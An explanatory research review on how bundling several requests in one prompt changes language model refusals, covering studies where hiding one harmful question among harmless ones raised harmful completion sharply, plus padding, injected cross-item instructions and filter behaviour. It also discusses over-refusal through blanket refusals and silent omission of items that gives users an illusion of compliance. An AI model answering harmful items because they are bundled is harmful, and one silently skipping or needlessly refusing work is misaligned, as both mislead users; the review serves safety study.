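# How the number and position of bundled requests affect language model refusals

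## Bundled requests and the ways a model can respond to them

People often give a language model more than one request in a single prompt. An office worker might paste in a list of ten tasks, such as tidying up an email, writing a spreadsheet formula and shortening meeting notes. The seventh might be to write a message that tricks a colleague into giving up a password. The model should decline the seventh task but has no reason to decline the other nine.

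A bundle is a prompt that contains several requests. Each request is an item, and its position in the order is its slot. A harmful request is an item that the model should decline even if it arrived alone. Researchers want to know whether a model declines a harmful request in a bundle as reliably as it does when the request arrives alone. If it doesn't, they want to know whether the number of other items, the length of the prompt or the slot causes the difference.

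Models process text as tokens, which OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, defines as units such as a word or a piece of a word. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take in at once. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) lists windows of 175,000 tokens for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1,000,000 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, both models from 2025. Ten office tasks might come to a thousand tokens, so the size of the window would not explain why a model mishandles the seventh.

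Models learn to refuse requests through safety training. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage version for models that reason in writing before they answer. In the first stage, the model trains on harmful prompts, each paired with written reasoning about the danger and a refusal. The second stage uses reinforcement learning: the model writes several answers to a prompt, a second model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores reward an explicit safety assessment, the absence of harmful content, agreement between reasoning and answer, and useful advice alongside the refusal. Each first-stage example pairs one harmful prompt with one refusal, so the habit of refusing may not carry over to a list that also contains nine harmless requests.

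### Four outcomes for the harmful item

The model can decline the seventh task and answer the other nine (selective refusal), decline the whole list because of the seventh task (blanket refusal), answer the other nine and skip the seventh without saying so (silent omission), or write the deceptive message, with or without a warning (completion).

OpenAI largely asks models to refuse selectively. When a model cannot fulfil an instruction, it should say so and then attempt the rest, and it should refuse outright only if there is no way to proceed. In one worked example, a user wants an advertisement for a roommate that excludes people of one race. In the approved reply, the model openly declines to include the exclusion and writes the rest of the advertisement. However, a few lines earlier, OpenAI writes that inapplicable instructions, which include any that conflict with a higher rule, "should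 typically be ignored". Read literally, this would let a model omit part of a request without saying so. The roommate example suggests that OpenAI doesn't mean it that way, and the company added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" in August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026).

Developers who build products on a model can set the same target in a system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every user message. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) includes a system prompt that instructs the model to decline the unsafe part of a request and offer a safe alternative. Training can also target selective refusal.

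Some replies fall between the four outcomes. For example, a model might answer the seventh task with two vague, unhelpful sentences and never mention that it is holding back. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how users perceive refusals, calls this partial compliance and says it creates an "illusion of compliance". The reply contains no harmful content, so it resembles a refusal in terms of safety. For the user it is closer to silent omission, because they can't tell whether the model refused or just answered poorly.

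### One set of responses, two rates

Researchers usually summarize such outcomes with either the refusal rate, the fraction of cases in which the model declines, or the harmful completion rate, the fraction in which it supplies the harmful content. For bundles, one rate can be a poor guide to the other, even though the two seem interchangeable for a single request. A hypothetical set of 100 ten-item bundles, each with one harmful item, illustrates the difference.

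| Outcome for the harmful item | Bundles | Counts as refusal | Counts as harmful completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective refusal | 40 | yes | no |
| Blanket refusal | 15 | yes | no |
| Silent omission | 25 | no | no |
| Completion | 20 | no | yes |

The refusal rate is 55% and the harmful completion rate is 20%. If the same 100 harmful requests, sent alone, had drawn 80 refusals and 20 completions, bundling would have lowered the refusal rate by 25 percentage points and left the harmful completion rate unchanged.

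The disagreement is entirely about how to interpret the 25 silent omissions. These responses contained no harmful content, but a model can skip an item for reasons unrelated to harm, such as losing track of a long list. One check is to count how often it skips harmless items. If it skips about a quarter of those too, the omissions are not evidence of a safety judgment, and a fair comparison excludes them. In the remaining 75 bundles, the model completed the harmful item 20 times, or 26.7%, compared with 20% when the same requests were sent alone. In that case, bundling did weaken refusal, and the omissions hid the effect. Omission is also weak protection, since a user who notices the gap can ask again.

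The refusal rate is also incomplete because it counts the 40 selective refusals and the 15 blanket ones equally, although the blanket refusals left 135 harmless items unanswered. Declining harmless requests is called over-refusal, and it needs to be counted separately.

Published scoring rules differ on how to treat a non-answer. The studies cited here scored replies to single requests, so their rules were not designed for skipped items. Wang, Zou and Wu (2026), in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, scored replies to 296 harmful requests and counted any reply containing usable help as compliance, even if it also contained a refusal sentence. Replies too repetitive or unclear to classify counted as neither refusal nor compliance, so the two rates "need not sum to one". *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) similarly classifies empty and off-topic replies as "unclear". *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*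 (2026), by contrast, counts an evasive reply with no substance as a refusal because the user gets no answer to act on. Applying that reasoning to silent omissions would raise the refusal rate in the hypothetical example from 55% to 80%.

The choice can matter a lot in real data. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) reports an audit of 200 Chinese and Hindi answers that an automated judge had labelled non-harmful. Only 40.0% were refusals. Another 51.5% were failures to produce a usable answer, or deflections over the language of the page or the reply. A "safe" label can therefore include many plain failures. The models were small (3 to 14 billion parameters) and each answered a single request using a retrieved web page, so the proportions are weak evidence about how a leading model would handle a list of requests in English.

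Searching replies for stock refusal phrases costs less than having models judge them, but it is less accurate. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, compared the two methods on single prompts. Matching opening phrases gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, against 20.9% from two judge models, because GPT-5 mini often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. Claude Opus 5 words its refusals conversationally, so phrase matching undercounted them, giving 7.0% against the judges' 11.5%. Phrase matching would be even less accurate on bundled requests, because a reply that refuses only the seventh item opens with ordinary answers to the first six.

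### Which part of the system refuses

When a user sees a refusal, the model may not have produced it. Jordan distinguishes three layers. An input filter, which is a classifier run by the provider, can stop a prompt before or during generation. The model can write a refusal. An output filter can hold back text that the model has already written. The filters are often guard models, which are separate classifiers that screen prompts or responses for harm.

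In August 2026, Jordan measured filter blocks and written refusals separately, using single prompts from public test sets. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of 1,319 prompts that look harmful but are not, the input filter for Claude Opus 5 blocked 17.4% of prompts and the model refused a further 6.2% in writing. The filter therefore caused about three quarters of the apparent over-refusal. Over the full pool of 7,664 prompts, which also included controversial and harmful ones, Opus 5 had 794 blocks and 790 written refusals. GPT-5.6 Sol had 146 blocks, two Gemini models had 38 and 19, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini had none. Output filters accounted for only four events in all.

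*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) gives a comparable breakdown for different models and requests in harmful categories such as violent crime. The models complied 21% of the time and declined in their own words 77% of the time, and a safety filter blocked the remaining 2%.

Whether a refusal comes from a filter or the model matters for bundles because the two can respond differently. An input filter that reads the whole prompt can only pass it or block it, so each block amounts to a blanket refusal. A filter that interrupts generation may leave six answers on the screen and nothing after them, which a careless scorer could mistake for silent omission. Selective refusal has to come from the model's own text, unless the provider splits the bundle and screens the items separately. A refusal rate that changes as a list grows might therefore reflect a change in the filter's behaviour, the model's,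 or both.

A filter that sees only the prompt also misses that models often reply safely to malicious prompts. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) collected 41,944 replies to single prompts from seven open-weight models, which anyone can download. The label for whether the prompt was malicious matched the label for whether the reply was harmful in only 50.46% of pairs, mostly because models gave safe replies to prompts marked malicious. This figure somewhat exaggerates the gap, because in two of the four prompt collections "malicious" means an attempt to override the model's instructions, which is not the same as asking for something harmful. But the same mismatch occurs whenever a model selectively refuses the one harmful item in a bundle, because the prompt contains harm and the reply is safe.

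### Harmful requests, harmful material and padding

Few experiments use true bundles, and two other set-ups are easy to confuse with them. In the first, the user makes a harmless request about harmful material, such as asking for a translation of a weapons manual.

Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, classify a task as harmful only if it would still be harmful without the user's text. They attached 1,357 harmful passages to nine harmless tasks and ran the combinations on nine models. When asked to translate, the models produced harmful output for 51.2% of the passages on average.

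Sources disagree on whether that is a failure. Chu and colleagues think it is, and cite a professional code that requires human translators to refuse such work. OpenAI instructs its models to carry out limited transformations, including translation, of restricted or sensitive text that a user supplies, because the user already has the text and the added risk is small. The models may not add dangerous detail or correct instructions meant to cause harm. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) goes further than OpenAI and classes a refusal to translate a dangerous question as an error. Everyone agrees on the right response to a harmful request, at least in clear cases, but researchers can disagree on the right response to harmful material, so a rate from a study of harmful material should not be read as a rate for harmful requests.

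The other set-up is padding, which adds text around a single request to make the prompt longer. One condition in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) places an explicit harmful request inside up to 64,000 tokens of context. Because the prompt contains only one request, selective and blanket refusal are the same, and the experiment cannot show how a model divides its reply among several requests.

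### Four variables that move together

A bundle can vary in its number of items, the position of the harmful item, its total length, and the share of the prompt's text that is harmful. But changing one of these usually changes the others.

If a model refuses a bundle of 20 items less often than a bundle of 5, any of several differences between the bundles could be responsible. Suppose each item is 100 tokens long and each bundle contains one harmful item. The larger bundle is 2,000 tokens long instead of 500, the harmful item makes up 5% of it instead of 20%, and the model has 15 more answers to write. The relative position of an item also changes, since the third item is in the middle of the shorter list but near the start of the longer one.

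The number of requests, the total length and the harmful item's share of that length are closely linked. If the harmful item has *h* tokens and the other *n* − 1 items average *a* tokens, the total length is *L* = *h* + (*n* − 1)*a*, and the harmful share is *h*/*L*. When all items are equally long, the share is 1/*n*, so number and share each determine the other. When *h* is fixed, any increase in length lowers the share, whether from new requests or from padding.

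Better designs can partly separate the effects of item count, prompt length and the harmful request's share of the prompt. An experimenter could compare three prompts, each 2,000 tokens long and containing the same 100-token harmful request. The first would add 19 other requests of 100 tokens each, the second four other requests of 475 tokens each, and the third 1,900 tokens of padding with no other request. Length and share are the same in all three, so a difference in refusal rates would suggest an effect of the number of items or of something that changes with it, such as how much the model has to write. To separate share from length, the experimenter could use a 400-token harmful request in a 2,000-token prompt, which raises the share from 5% to 20%. However, a longer harmful request may also be easier to recognise as harmful.

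### The null hypothesis

The natural baseline is that the model treats each item as if it stood alone. If it refuses a harmful request 80% of the time on its own, it should refuse that request 80% of the time in any bundle, regardless of the number of items, position, length or share. Bundling could raise or lower this rate. A long list might make refusal less likely, or one harmful item might make the model more likely to refuse the others.

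Testing this requires repeated trials, because a model may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. Jordan took harmless prompts that a model had refused once and sent each of them four more times. Claude Opus 5 gave a mixture of refusals and answers on 10.1% of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 15.0%. Under a looser rule for cases where the judges disagreed, the figures for all six models rose to between 21.8% and 34.5%. Repeated trials also reduce sampling error. If the true rate is 80%, a sample of 100 independent bundles has a standard error of 4 points, so an observed 75% would be only weak evidence that the true rate was below 80%.

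When a bundle contains several harmful requests, researchers have to count completions per request, not per bundle. Suppose a model completes each harmful request 5% of the time, independently of the rest. With ten of them in one bundle, the chance that it completes at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A researcher who scored whole bundles would see a steep rise from 5%, even though the null hypothesis was true.

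The null hypothesis does not describe ideal behaviour either, because a good model should not judge the items in a bundle separately if one reveals what another is for. For example, OpenAI wants its models to decline a simple volume calculation, harmless in itself, once the user has said that it is for building a bomb. A clean test therefore needs unrelated items, like the office worker's ten.

An experiment with multi-turn conversations gives some reason to doubt the null hypothesis. Jordan also had nine models answer one harmless question before a borderline request for a negative opinion about an institution, with the two sent as successive turns rather than in one prompt. All nine became less willing to give the opinion, by 17.8 points on average. The drop did not reappear when Jordan took the requests from public benchmarks.

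## How many other requests there are, and how much of the prompt is harmful

The most direct test of the null hypothesis is to take a request that a model refuses when sent alone, surround it with harmless requests, and see whether the model still refuses. In *SequentialBreak*, a workshop paper about defeating safeguards, Saiem, Shanto and colleagues (2025) found that models answered a harmful item placed among harmless ones. In *Safety in Batches?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with more controls and also varied the number of harmless requests.

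### One harmful question among harmless ones

Developers sometimes save money by putting many questions into one prompt, so that the model processes the shared instructions once instead of once per question. Kim and colleagues tested whether this practice, called batch prompting, weakens refusals. They took 100 harmful questions from JailbreakBench, a public test set, and put each one in a prompt with 11 unrelated harmless questions. These prompts are true bundles, since the model is asked to answer every question. A reply counted as harmful if at least two of three guard models flagged it.

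| Model | Harmful completion rate, question alone | Harmful completion rate, 12-question bundle |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2% | 55% |
| Phi-4 14B | 0% | 65% |
| Qwen3 8B | 2% | 82% |
| GPT-5.3 Chat | 0% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 53% |

Six models that almost never answered the harmful questions alone answered more than half of the first test set when other questions came with them. On a second set of 313 harmful questions, the answer rates were below 1% when the questions were asked alone and between 40.6% and 85.3% when they were bundled. At face value, these results refute the null hypothesis that bundling has no effect.

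However, the bundles also contained rules for writing the answers that discouraged refusals and warnings, so the rates in the table reflect those rules as well as the added questions. An office worker's list of ten tasks would not normally include such rules, and the rates for that list would probably be lower.

The rules can't be the only reason the models stopped refusing, though, because the position of the harmful question and the topic of the harmless ones also made a substantial difference. In bundles of seven questions, Llama 3.1's harmful completion rate ranged from 5% to 48% depending on the harmful question's position. Phi-4 answered 65% of the harmful questions when the harmless ones were unrelated, but 12% when they were on a related subject. For Llama 3.1 the rate fell from 55% to 31%, and for GPT-5.3 Chat from 52% to 42%.

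Kim and colleagues also varied the number of questions in the bundle for three models. The harmful completion rate rose steeply with the first few harmless questions and then levelled off. On Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, going from 12 questions to 90 produced no further rise. They conclude that the bundle's structure causes the effect, not its length, because they would expect a length effect to keep growing as bundles got longer. When they padded Qwen3's 12-question bundles to more than four times their length, the rate stayed close to 80%.

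I think this argument has a gap.

The padding was added to bundles that were already on the plateau, where 78 more questions also made no difference. A factor that causes the steep early rise could easily have no effect on the plateau.

The harmful share is one such factor. If all the questions are equally long, the harmful one makes up 100% of the questions' text when it is alone, 50% in a pair, 20% in a bundle of five and about 8% in a bundle of 12. Adding more questions can lower the share by at most another 8 points. An effect of the harmful share would therefore also produce a steep rise and then a plateau, as would an effect of the number of questions if a handful were enough to produce the full effect.

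Varying the number of questions while holding the prompt's length and harmful share constant would separate these explanations, but no evaluation from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done so.

Kim and colleagues counted harmful completions, so silently skipped requests can't have inflated their rates. However, the rates don't show whether the remaining refusals covered only the harmful requests or the whole prompt. The results also date from April 2026, so newer models may behave differently.

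### How items in one prompt affect each other

Studies of labelling show in more detail how the contents of a prompt interact. In these studies, a user gives the model a batch of texts and asks it to label each one. The task is harmless even when some of the texts are harmful, so nobody expects a refusal. The studies can show whether a model labels each text in a batch as it would label that text alone.

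Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, gave five open-weight models with 4 to 9 billion parameters the same 2,000 social-media comments in random batches of 25 and asked how harmful each comment was. They then shuffled the comments into new batches and asked again. The new batches changed 13.0% to 16.2% of decisions about whether a comment was harmful, depending on the model. Trivial edits, such as renaming the labels or rewording the instruction, changed only 4.4% to 6.5% of decisions. In four larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, new batches changed 6% to 15% of decisions on this task and on a second one, grading short answers.

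These changes barely affected average accuracy. Xie and Alanwar measured how well each model ranked harmful comments above harmless ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Batching changed the five small models' scores by between −0.033 and +0.010 across the two tasks. Some comments switched from being classified as harmless to harmful and others switched the other way, and the errors largely cancelled out.

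If a model flags a certain comment in a fraction *p* of all possible batches, the chance that two random batches lead to different decisions is 2*p*(1 − *p*). The same formula would apply to a harmful request. If a model refuses the request in 80% of possible bundles, two random bundles give different outcomes 32% of the time. If the model also refuses 80% of such requests when they arrive alone, a study that reports only the average would find no effect of bundling, even though the outcome for a particular user would depend on the other requests in the bundle.

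Some models also became more lenient. Gemma 4 flagged 49% of the comments when given them one at a time and 31% in batches, and Granite 3.3 went from 59% to 43%. Three of the four larger models also flagged fewer comments in batches, by 9 to 17 percentage points. Xie and Alanwar cite a similar 2024 finding by Matter and colleagues that GPT-4 labelled violent speech less often in larger batches. But Qwen3 4B went from 58% to 60%, and GLM-4 stayed at 48%. Gemma 4 and Granite 3.3 ranked the comments slightly better in batches than alone, so they seem to have applied a higher threshold for harm rather than become worse at recognising it. A similar rise in a model's threshold for refusing would lower its refusal rate in bundles, but the study tested only how models grade comments, which is a different task from deciding whether to answer a request.

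Xie and Alanwar also found that most of the interference came from the order of the comments and the position of the comment being judged. Which other comments shared the prompt accounted for 11% to 22% of the variation. To see how the rest of the batch affects a verdict, they stopped the model just before it gave one and edited the preceding text. Replacing the model's earlier verdicts with those from another batch changed 7% to 23% of decisions, and replacing the other comments changed 9% to 26%. In a bundle of requests, the model's earlier answers correspond to these earlier verdicts, so a model that reaches the seventh task may be responding to its six previous answers as well as to the user's list.

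The effect was much weaker where the right verdict was clear. In the easy task of rating the sentiment of customer reviews, putting the reviews in new batches changed only 2.9% to 3.9% of the models' decisions. This suggests that the other items in a bundle would matter more for borderline requests than for blatant ones. Kim and colleagues' results don't fit this well, since their models refused nearly all of the questions when each was asked alone. The rules that discouraged refusals may account for some of the difference.

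Batching can also push the share of items a model accepts towards a middling level. Hida, Ribeiro and Hida (2026), in *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews*, asked two models to decide which scientific papers belonged in a literature review, either one at a time or in batches of 20. Batching changed 5.6% to 26.7% of Llama 3.3 70B's decisions and 1.3% to 14.0% of GPT-5 mini's. Llama's acceptance rate rose by 3.5 to 10.5 percentage points in four reviews where fewer than 20% of the papers qualified, and fell by 25.3 points in the one review where 53% qualified. GPT-5 mini's rate also fell in that review, by 11.0 points, but showed no consistent direction in the others.

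If refusals followed Llama's pattern, a single harmful item among 20 would be more likely to be refused, because the model would tend to refuse more than one item in 20. It would also refuse more harmless items by mistake. In one review, batching led Llama to accept 101 papers that it had rejected individually, and only 29 of them belonged. Kim and colleagues found the opposite for harmful requests, which is a reason not to assume that results from labelling apply to refusals. The evidence for Llama's pattern also comes from a single balanced review.

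The content of the other items may matter more than their presence. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, an audit of small decision-making models, compared asking questions separately with asking them in pairs.

 

In this audit, published in November 2026, pairing questions changed 15.2% of one nine-billion-parameter model's multiple-choice answers. In a follow-up on half as many inputs, a second question changed 11.1% of answers when it concerned the same input and 0.4% when it was an irrelevant dummy question. Kim and colleagues, however, found that unrelated questions weakened refusals more than related ones did. The two results are compatible if the effects have different causes. A related question can change how a model interprets the material, but a question close to a dangerous subject may also make the model more likely to detect the danger.

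The audit also found that requests bundled in one prompt do not always reach the model together. One model's answers hardly changed when questions were bundled, and the token counts showed that the serving software had split the prompt and sent each question separately. For another model, large changes disappeared after a software update.

Yue and Yao (2025), in *Efficient but Vulnerable*, studied the extreme case, in which someone writes one item to change the answers to the others. They built 8,000 test cases from batches of five mathematics or reading questions, and in each batch they added an instruction about all the answers to one question. The instruction took effect in 62.8% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers and 92.5% of GPT-4o's. Doubling the batch to ten questions lowered the rate by less than a point for GPT-4o and by 4 to 5 points for the two smallest models, so a larger batch did little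 to isolate the questions from each other.

None of the models refused a batch or warned that one question was interfering with the rest. When the added text was openly hateful, compliance fell to between 10.1% and 30.9% for six of the seven models, though DeepSeek-R1 still complied 95.1% of the time. The office worker's tasks contain no instructions about each other, so these rates are weak evidence of how often ordinary items interfere. But they do show that models don't process the items in a prompt in isolation.

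### Other tasks as padding

Researchers can also study extra requests by adding them as padding that the model should ignore. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) used this method to test GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Grok 4 Fast as agents, meaning that the models used tools to carry out tasks in several steps. The tasks came from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks such as fraud and disinformation, and the tools were simulated so that nothing reached the real world.

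Hadeliya and colleagues lengthened the prompts with four kinds of padding: random tokens, fiction, articles related to the category of the task, and descriptions of other tasks. With the last kind, which they call multi-task padding, the prompt told the model to complete only the main task and ignore the rest, so it tests one request surrounded by padding rather than a bundle of requests. Some of these other tasks were also harmful, so the padding changed both the number of tasks and the amount of harmful text in the prompt.

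Multi-task padding lowered GPT-4.1 nano's scores on harmful tasks the most, followed by random tokens, related articles and fiction. Length alone can't explain this order, because the experiment compared the four kinds of padding at matching lengths. Grok 4 Fast didn't show this pattern, which Hadeliya and colleagues attribute to its high refusal rate.

The harm score measures how much of a harmful task the agent completed, so the lowest score doesn't necessarily indicate the strongest refusal. An agent can also score low because it called the wrong tool, lost track of the steps or worked on the wrong task. If *r* is the refusal rate and *c* is the average score on the tasks the agent attempts, the overall score is roughly (1 − *r*)*c*, which falls if the agent refuses more often or does worse on the tasks it attempts.

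GPT-4.1 nano's results with random padding show how much competence can matter. At 200,000 tokens, its refusal rate on harmful tasks had risen from about 5% to nearly 40%, and its score on them had fallen to about a third of its original value. Its score on harmless tasks had halved, from 80% to 40%. If its competence on harmful tasks also halved, the formula predicts a harm score of (0.60 ÷ 0.95) × 0.5, or about 32% of the original. That is close to the drop Hadeliya and colleagues observed, and the loss of competence accounts for more of it than the extra refusals do. The calculation is rough, because an agent can earn partial credit before it refuses, and some of the points lost on harmless tasks may also be due to refusals.

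No such calculation is possible for multi-task padding, because Hadeliya and colleagues compared the kinds of padding by score and reported refusal rates only for random tokens. The low scores may mean that other task descriptions made GPT-4.1 nano refuse more often, or only that they made the right task harder to identify. The second explanation seems at least as likely, because the model had to pick one task out of many similar ones.

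### The harmful share of a text

None of the experiments described so far separates the harmful share from the number of requests. Chu and colleagues varied the share directly in their study of harmful material in harmless tasks. They shortened 94 hateful passages to about 100 tokens each and built texts of ten segments of that length. At a share of 10%, the text began with one hateful segment, followed by nine harmless ones. At 30%, it began with three copies of the hateful segment, and at 100% it was ten copies. They asked six models to translate the texts, and human annotators decided whether each reply was harmful.

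Four of the models produced harmful replies less often when the hateful passage made up a larger share of the document they were asked to translate. As the share rose from 10% to 100%, the rate of harmful replies fell by 48.9 percentage points on Gemma, 34.4 on Llama 2, 28.9 on Llama 3 and 32.2 on GPT-4 Turbo, though the decline was not perfectly steady.

Of the other two models, GPT-3.5 Turbo translated almost everything, whatever share of the prompt was harmful. Vicuna produced fewer harmful replies when the share was low, but the annotators found that its output had become unstable and that it was not refusing. Harmful completion rates therefore need checking by hand, because they can fall even when a model isn't refusing.

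This test kept the total length the same, which is an advantage over comparing short and long bundles. However, the amount of hateful text rose along with its share of the prompt, from 100 tokens to 1,000. The models might have responded to the larger amount rather than to the larger share, or to the oddity of one passage repeated ten times.

In a separate test, Chu and colleagues repeated a hateful passage without adding any harmless text, so the amount of hateful text rose while its share of the prompt stayed at 100%. On Gemma and GPT-4 Turbo, harmful replies became only slightly less common, and the annotators traced that small decline to replies that questioned the repetition. On Llama 2 and Llama 3, harmful replies became more common, but only when the text approached the longest input the models could handle. Since more hateful text did not by itself make the models refuse more, the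 harmless text around it is the more likely explanation for the large differences in the share test.

When Chu and colleagues replaced five copies of one hateful passage with five different hateful passages, GPT-4 Turbo's rate of harmful replies fell by 30 points. Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 also gave fewer harmful replies. Kim and colleagues tested prompts that bundled separate questions and found that adding more harmful questions lowered the harmful completion rate. Both results suggest that several distinct signs of harm are easier for a model to act on than one. If so, the office worker's list, with one bad task out of ten, is harder for a model to handle safely than a list with several bad tasks.

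The sizes of these effects may not apply to current bundles, for several reasons. The hateful segments always came first, so the test did not measure how share and position interact. The models date from 2023 and 2024, as Chu and colleagues used GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro in their main experiment but not in the share test. The effect also depended on the task. When the models wrote new posts on the topic of the text instead of translating it, the trend was similar but much smaller, at 7.4 points for GPT-4 Turbo. Most importantly, the test used harmful material rather than harmful requests, and a model might treat a harmful request more strictly at every share.

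### Finding harmful sentences in a longer list

To refuse selectively, a model has to identify which item is harmful. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) tested that ability on its own in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*. They gave Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B numbered lists of sentences from social media and Wikipedia comments, and asked for the numbers of the hateful, offensive or toxic ones. The task was again harmless even though the material was harmful, so the models had no reason to refuse.

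The study measures recall, the fraction of harmful sentences that the model finds, and precision, the fraction of the sentences it flags that are harmful. When the models saw sentences one at a time, recall was high but precision was often low. For example, Llama 3 found 98% of the toxic sentences in one collection, but only 28% of the sentences it flagged were toxic.

When Ghorbanpour and Fraser kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones, up to a total of 200, recall and precision both fell. When they kept the length of the list fixed and raised the harmful share from 5% to 50%, both measures rose. So the harmful share matters even when length doesn't change, which agrees with the translation results.

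The fall in recall is better evidence of a problem than the fall in precision, because precision can fall even if the model's judgment stays the same. Suppose a model always finds 90% of harmful sentences and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. In a list with ten of each, it flags nine harmful sentences and one harmless one, for a precision of 90%. With the same ten harmful sentences and 190 harmless ones, it flags nine harmful and 19 harmless, and precision drops to 32%. Recall is 90% in both lists. A fall in recall therefore means that the model is missing harmful sentences it would have caught in a shorter list.

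Despite these errors, the models flagged roughly the right number of sentences in lists, but far too many when they judged sentences individually. Ghorbanpour and Fraser suggest that a list helps a model estimate how many sentences are harmful, but doesn't give it enough evidence to identify which ones.

A model that detects some harm in a list but can't locate it has no good basis for refusing only the harmful request. It might decline the whole list, decline the wrong task or answer everything. The experiment didn't test whether models fail this way when they answer requests, since naming a harmful sentence is a different task from declining to act on one. It also used random collections of sentences and small models from 2024. A current model would probably have little trouble spotting a request to trick a colleague out of a password among nine ordinary office tasks, but Kim and colleagues'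 results suggest that a model that recognises such a request on its own may still fail to refuse it when it is bundled with others.

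## How long the prompt is

Adding requests to a bundle also makes the prompt longer, so length alone might explain why a model answers a harmful question in a bundle after refusing it on its own. Researchers can test this by padding a single harmful request. If padding weakened refusals as much as bundling does, the other requests might matter only because they lengthen the prompt.

### An explicit request inside a book

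*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* includes the most direct test of prompt length, as a control condition. The researchers took 100 requests from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests, inserted each one word for word at a random point in text from books, and ended the prompt with a neutral question about the inserted text. They tested 15 models with no book text, with 16,000 tokens of context, and with 64,000 tokens, and measured the safety ratio, the fraction of responses that did not fully comply.

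| Model | No book text | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 96% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 96% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 91% | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 89% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 55% |
| Average of all 15 models | 100% | 96% | 95% |

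For most models, a long prompt made little difference to how often they refused an explicit request. The exception was Gemini 3 Flash, which fully complied with 45 of the 100 requests at 64,000 tokens and accounts for more than half of the drop in the average safety ratio. The other 14 models averaged 97.6% at 16,000 tokens and 97.4% at 64,000. Models refused much less often when they had to infer the harmful intent from the text, with an average safety ratio of about 42% at 64,000 tokens.

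With only 100 requests, small differences between models mean little. A model that complied with 3% of requests in the long run would have about a 5% chance of refusing all 100. The researchers therefore repeated the test on three open-weight models with all 520 AdvBench requests, and the averages were similar, at 100%, 97.9% and 97.4%. The drop was larger for 100 requests from HarmBench, another public collection. There GPT-oss-20b went from 98% to 88% at 16,000 tokens and then rose to 92% at 64,000, while GPT-oss-120b went from 97% to 95% and then 91%.

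In most of these results, the decline came with the first 16,000 tokens, and quadrupling the length from there added little or nothing. Length may have most of its effect early, but the harmful share of the prompt could also explain the pattern, as it could for Kim and colleagues' bundles. A 20-token request is only about 0.1% of a 16,000-token prompt, so making the prompt longer can't reduce that share much further.

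The experiment can't separate these explanations. It also has no measurements between zero and 16,000 tokens, the range where most bundles, including the office worker's list, would fall.

The set-up also differs from an ordinary harmful request because the user's question is neutral and the harmful request is part of the text the question refers to. That can't explain the drop by itself, since the same neutral question followed the request when there was no book text. But a model may be less able to distinguish an instruction from part of a document when a whole book surrounds the request.

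Prompt length probably doesn't explain most of the bundling effect. Kim and colleagues produced the effect with only 11 short harmless questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 66% of the harmful questions in those bundles, while its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, fully complied with none of the 100 requests hidden in books. This comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because the bundles came with rules that discouraged refusals and Kim and colleagues used a looser definition of a harmful reply.

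Gemini 3 Flash is the only model tested in both experiments, and it did badly in both, with harmful completion rates of 53% in a bundle of 12 questions and 45% in a 64,000-token prompt. Length could be a larger part of the problem for that model.

### Refusals and other failures to comply

A safety ratio of 95% means that 95% of responses scored below 5 on a judge model's scale from 1 to 5, not that models refused 95% of the requests. A response scored 1 if it was a refusal, 2 if it offered a warning or general remarks, 3 if it engaged with the request without due caution, 4 if it contained prohibited content but did not directly fulfil the request, and 5 if it fully complied.

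The safety ratio is therefore 100% minus a strict harmful completion rate. A model could shift from firm refusals to partial answers as the prompt grew and still keep a ratio of 100%. It could also score as safe by overlooking the request and discussing the book. In a parallel test at 64,000 tokens, for example, GPT-oss-20b correctly identified only 75% of harmless requests. However, the judge was given only the request and the response, so a long prompt couldn't distort its scoring directly. Two other judge models gave the same score more than 96% of the time.

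Hadeliya and colleagues measured refusal itself in four models acting as agents with simulated tools. They placed up to 200,000 random tokens after the description of each harmful task, and refusal rates changed differently across the models.

| Model | Context window (tokens) | Refusal rate on harmful tasks | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1,000,000 | rose from about 5% to nearly 40% | halved |
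| Grok 4 Fast | 2,000,000 | fell from about 80% to between 10% and 40% | fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 | dipped slightly, then jumped near the limit of the window | fell by 10 points |
| GPT-5 | 400,000 | stayed very high up to 150,000 tokens | stable up to 10,000 tokens, the longest padding tried |

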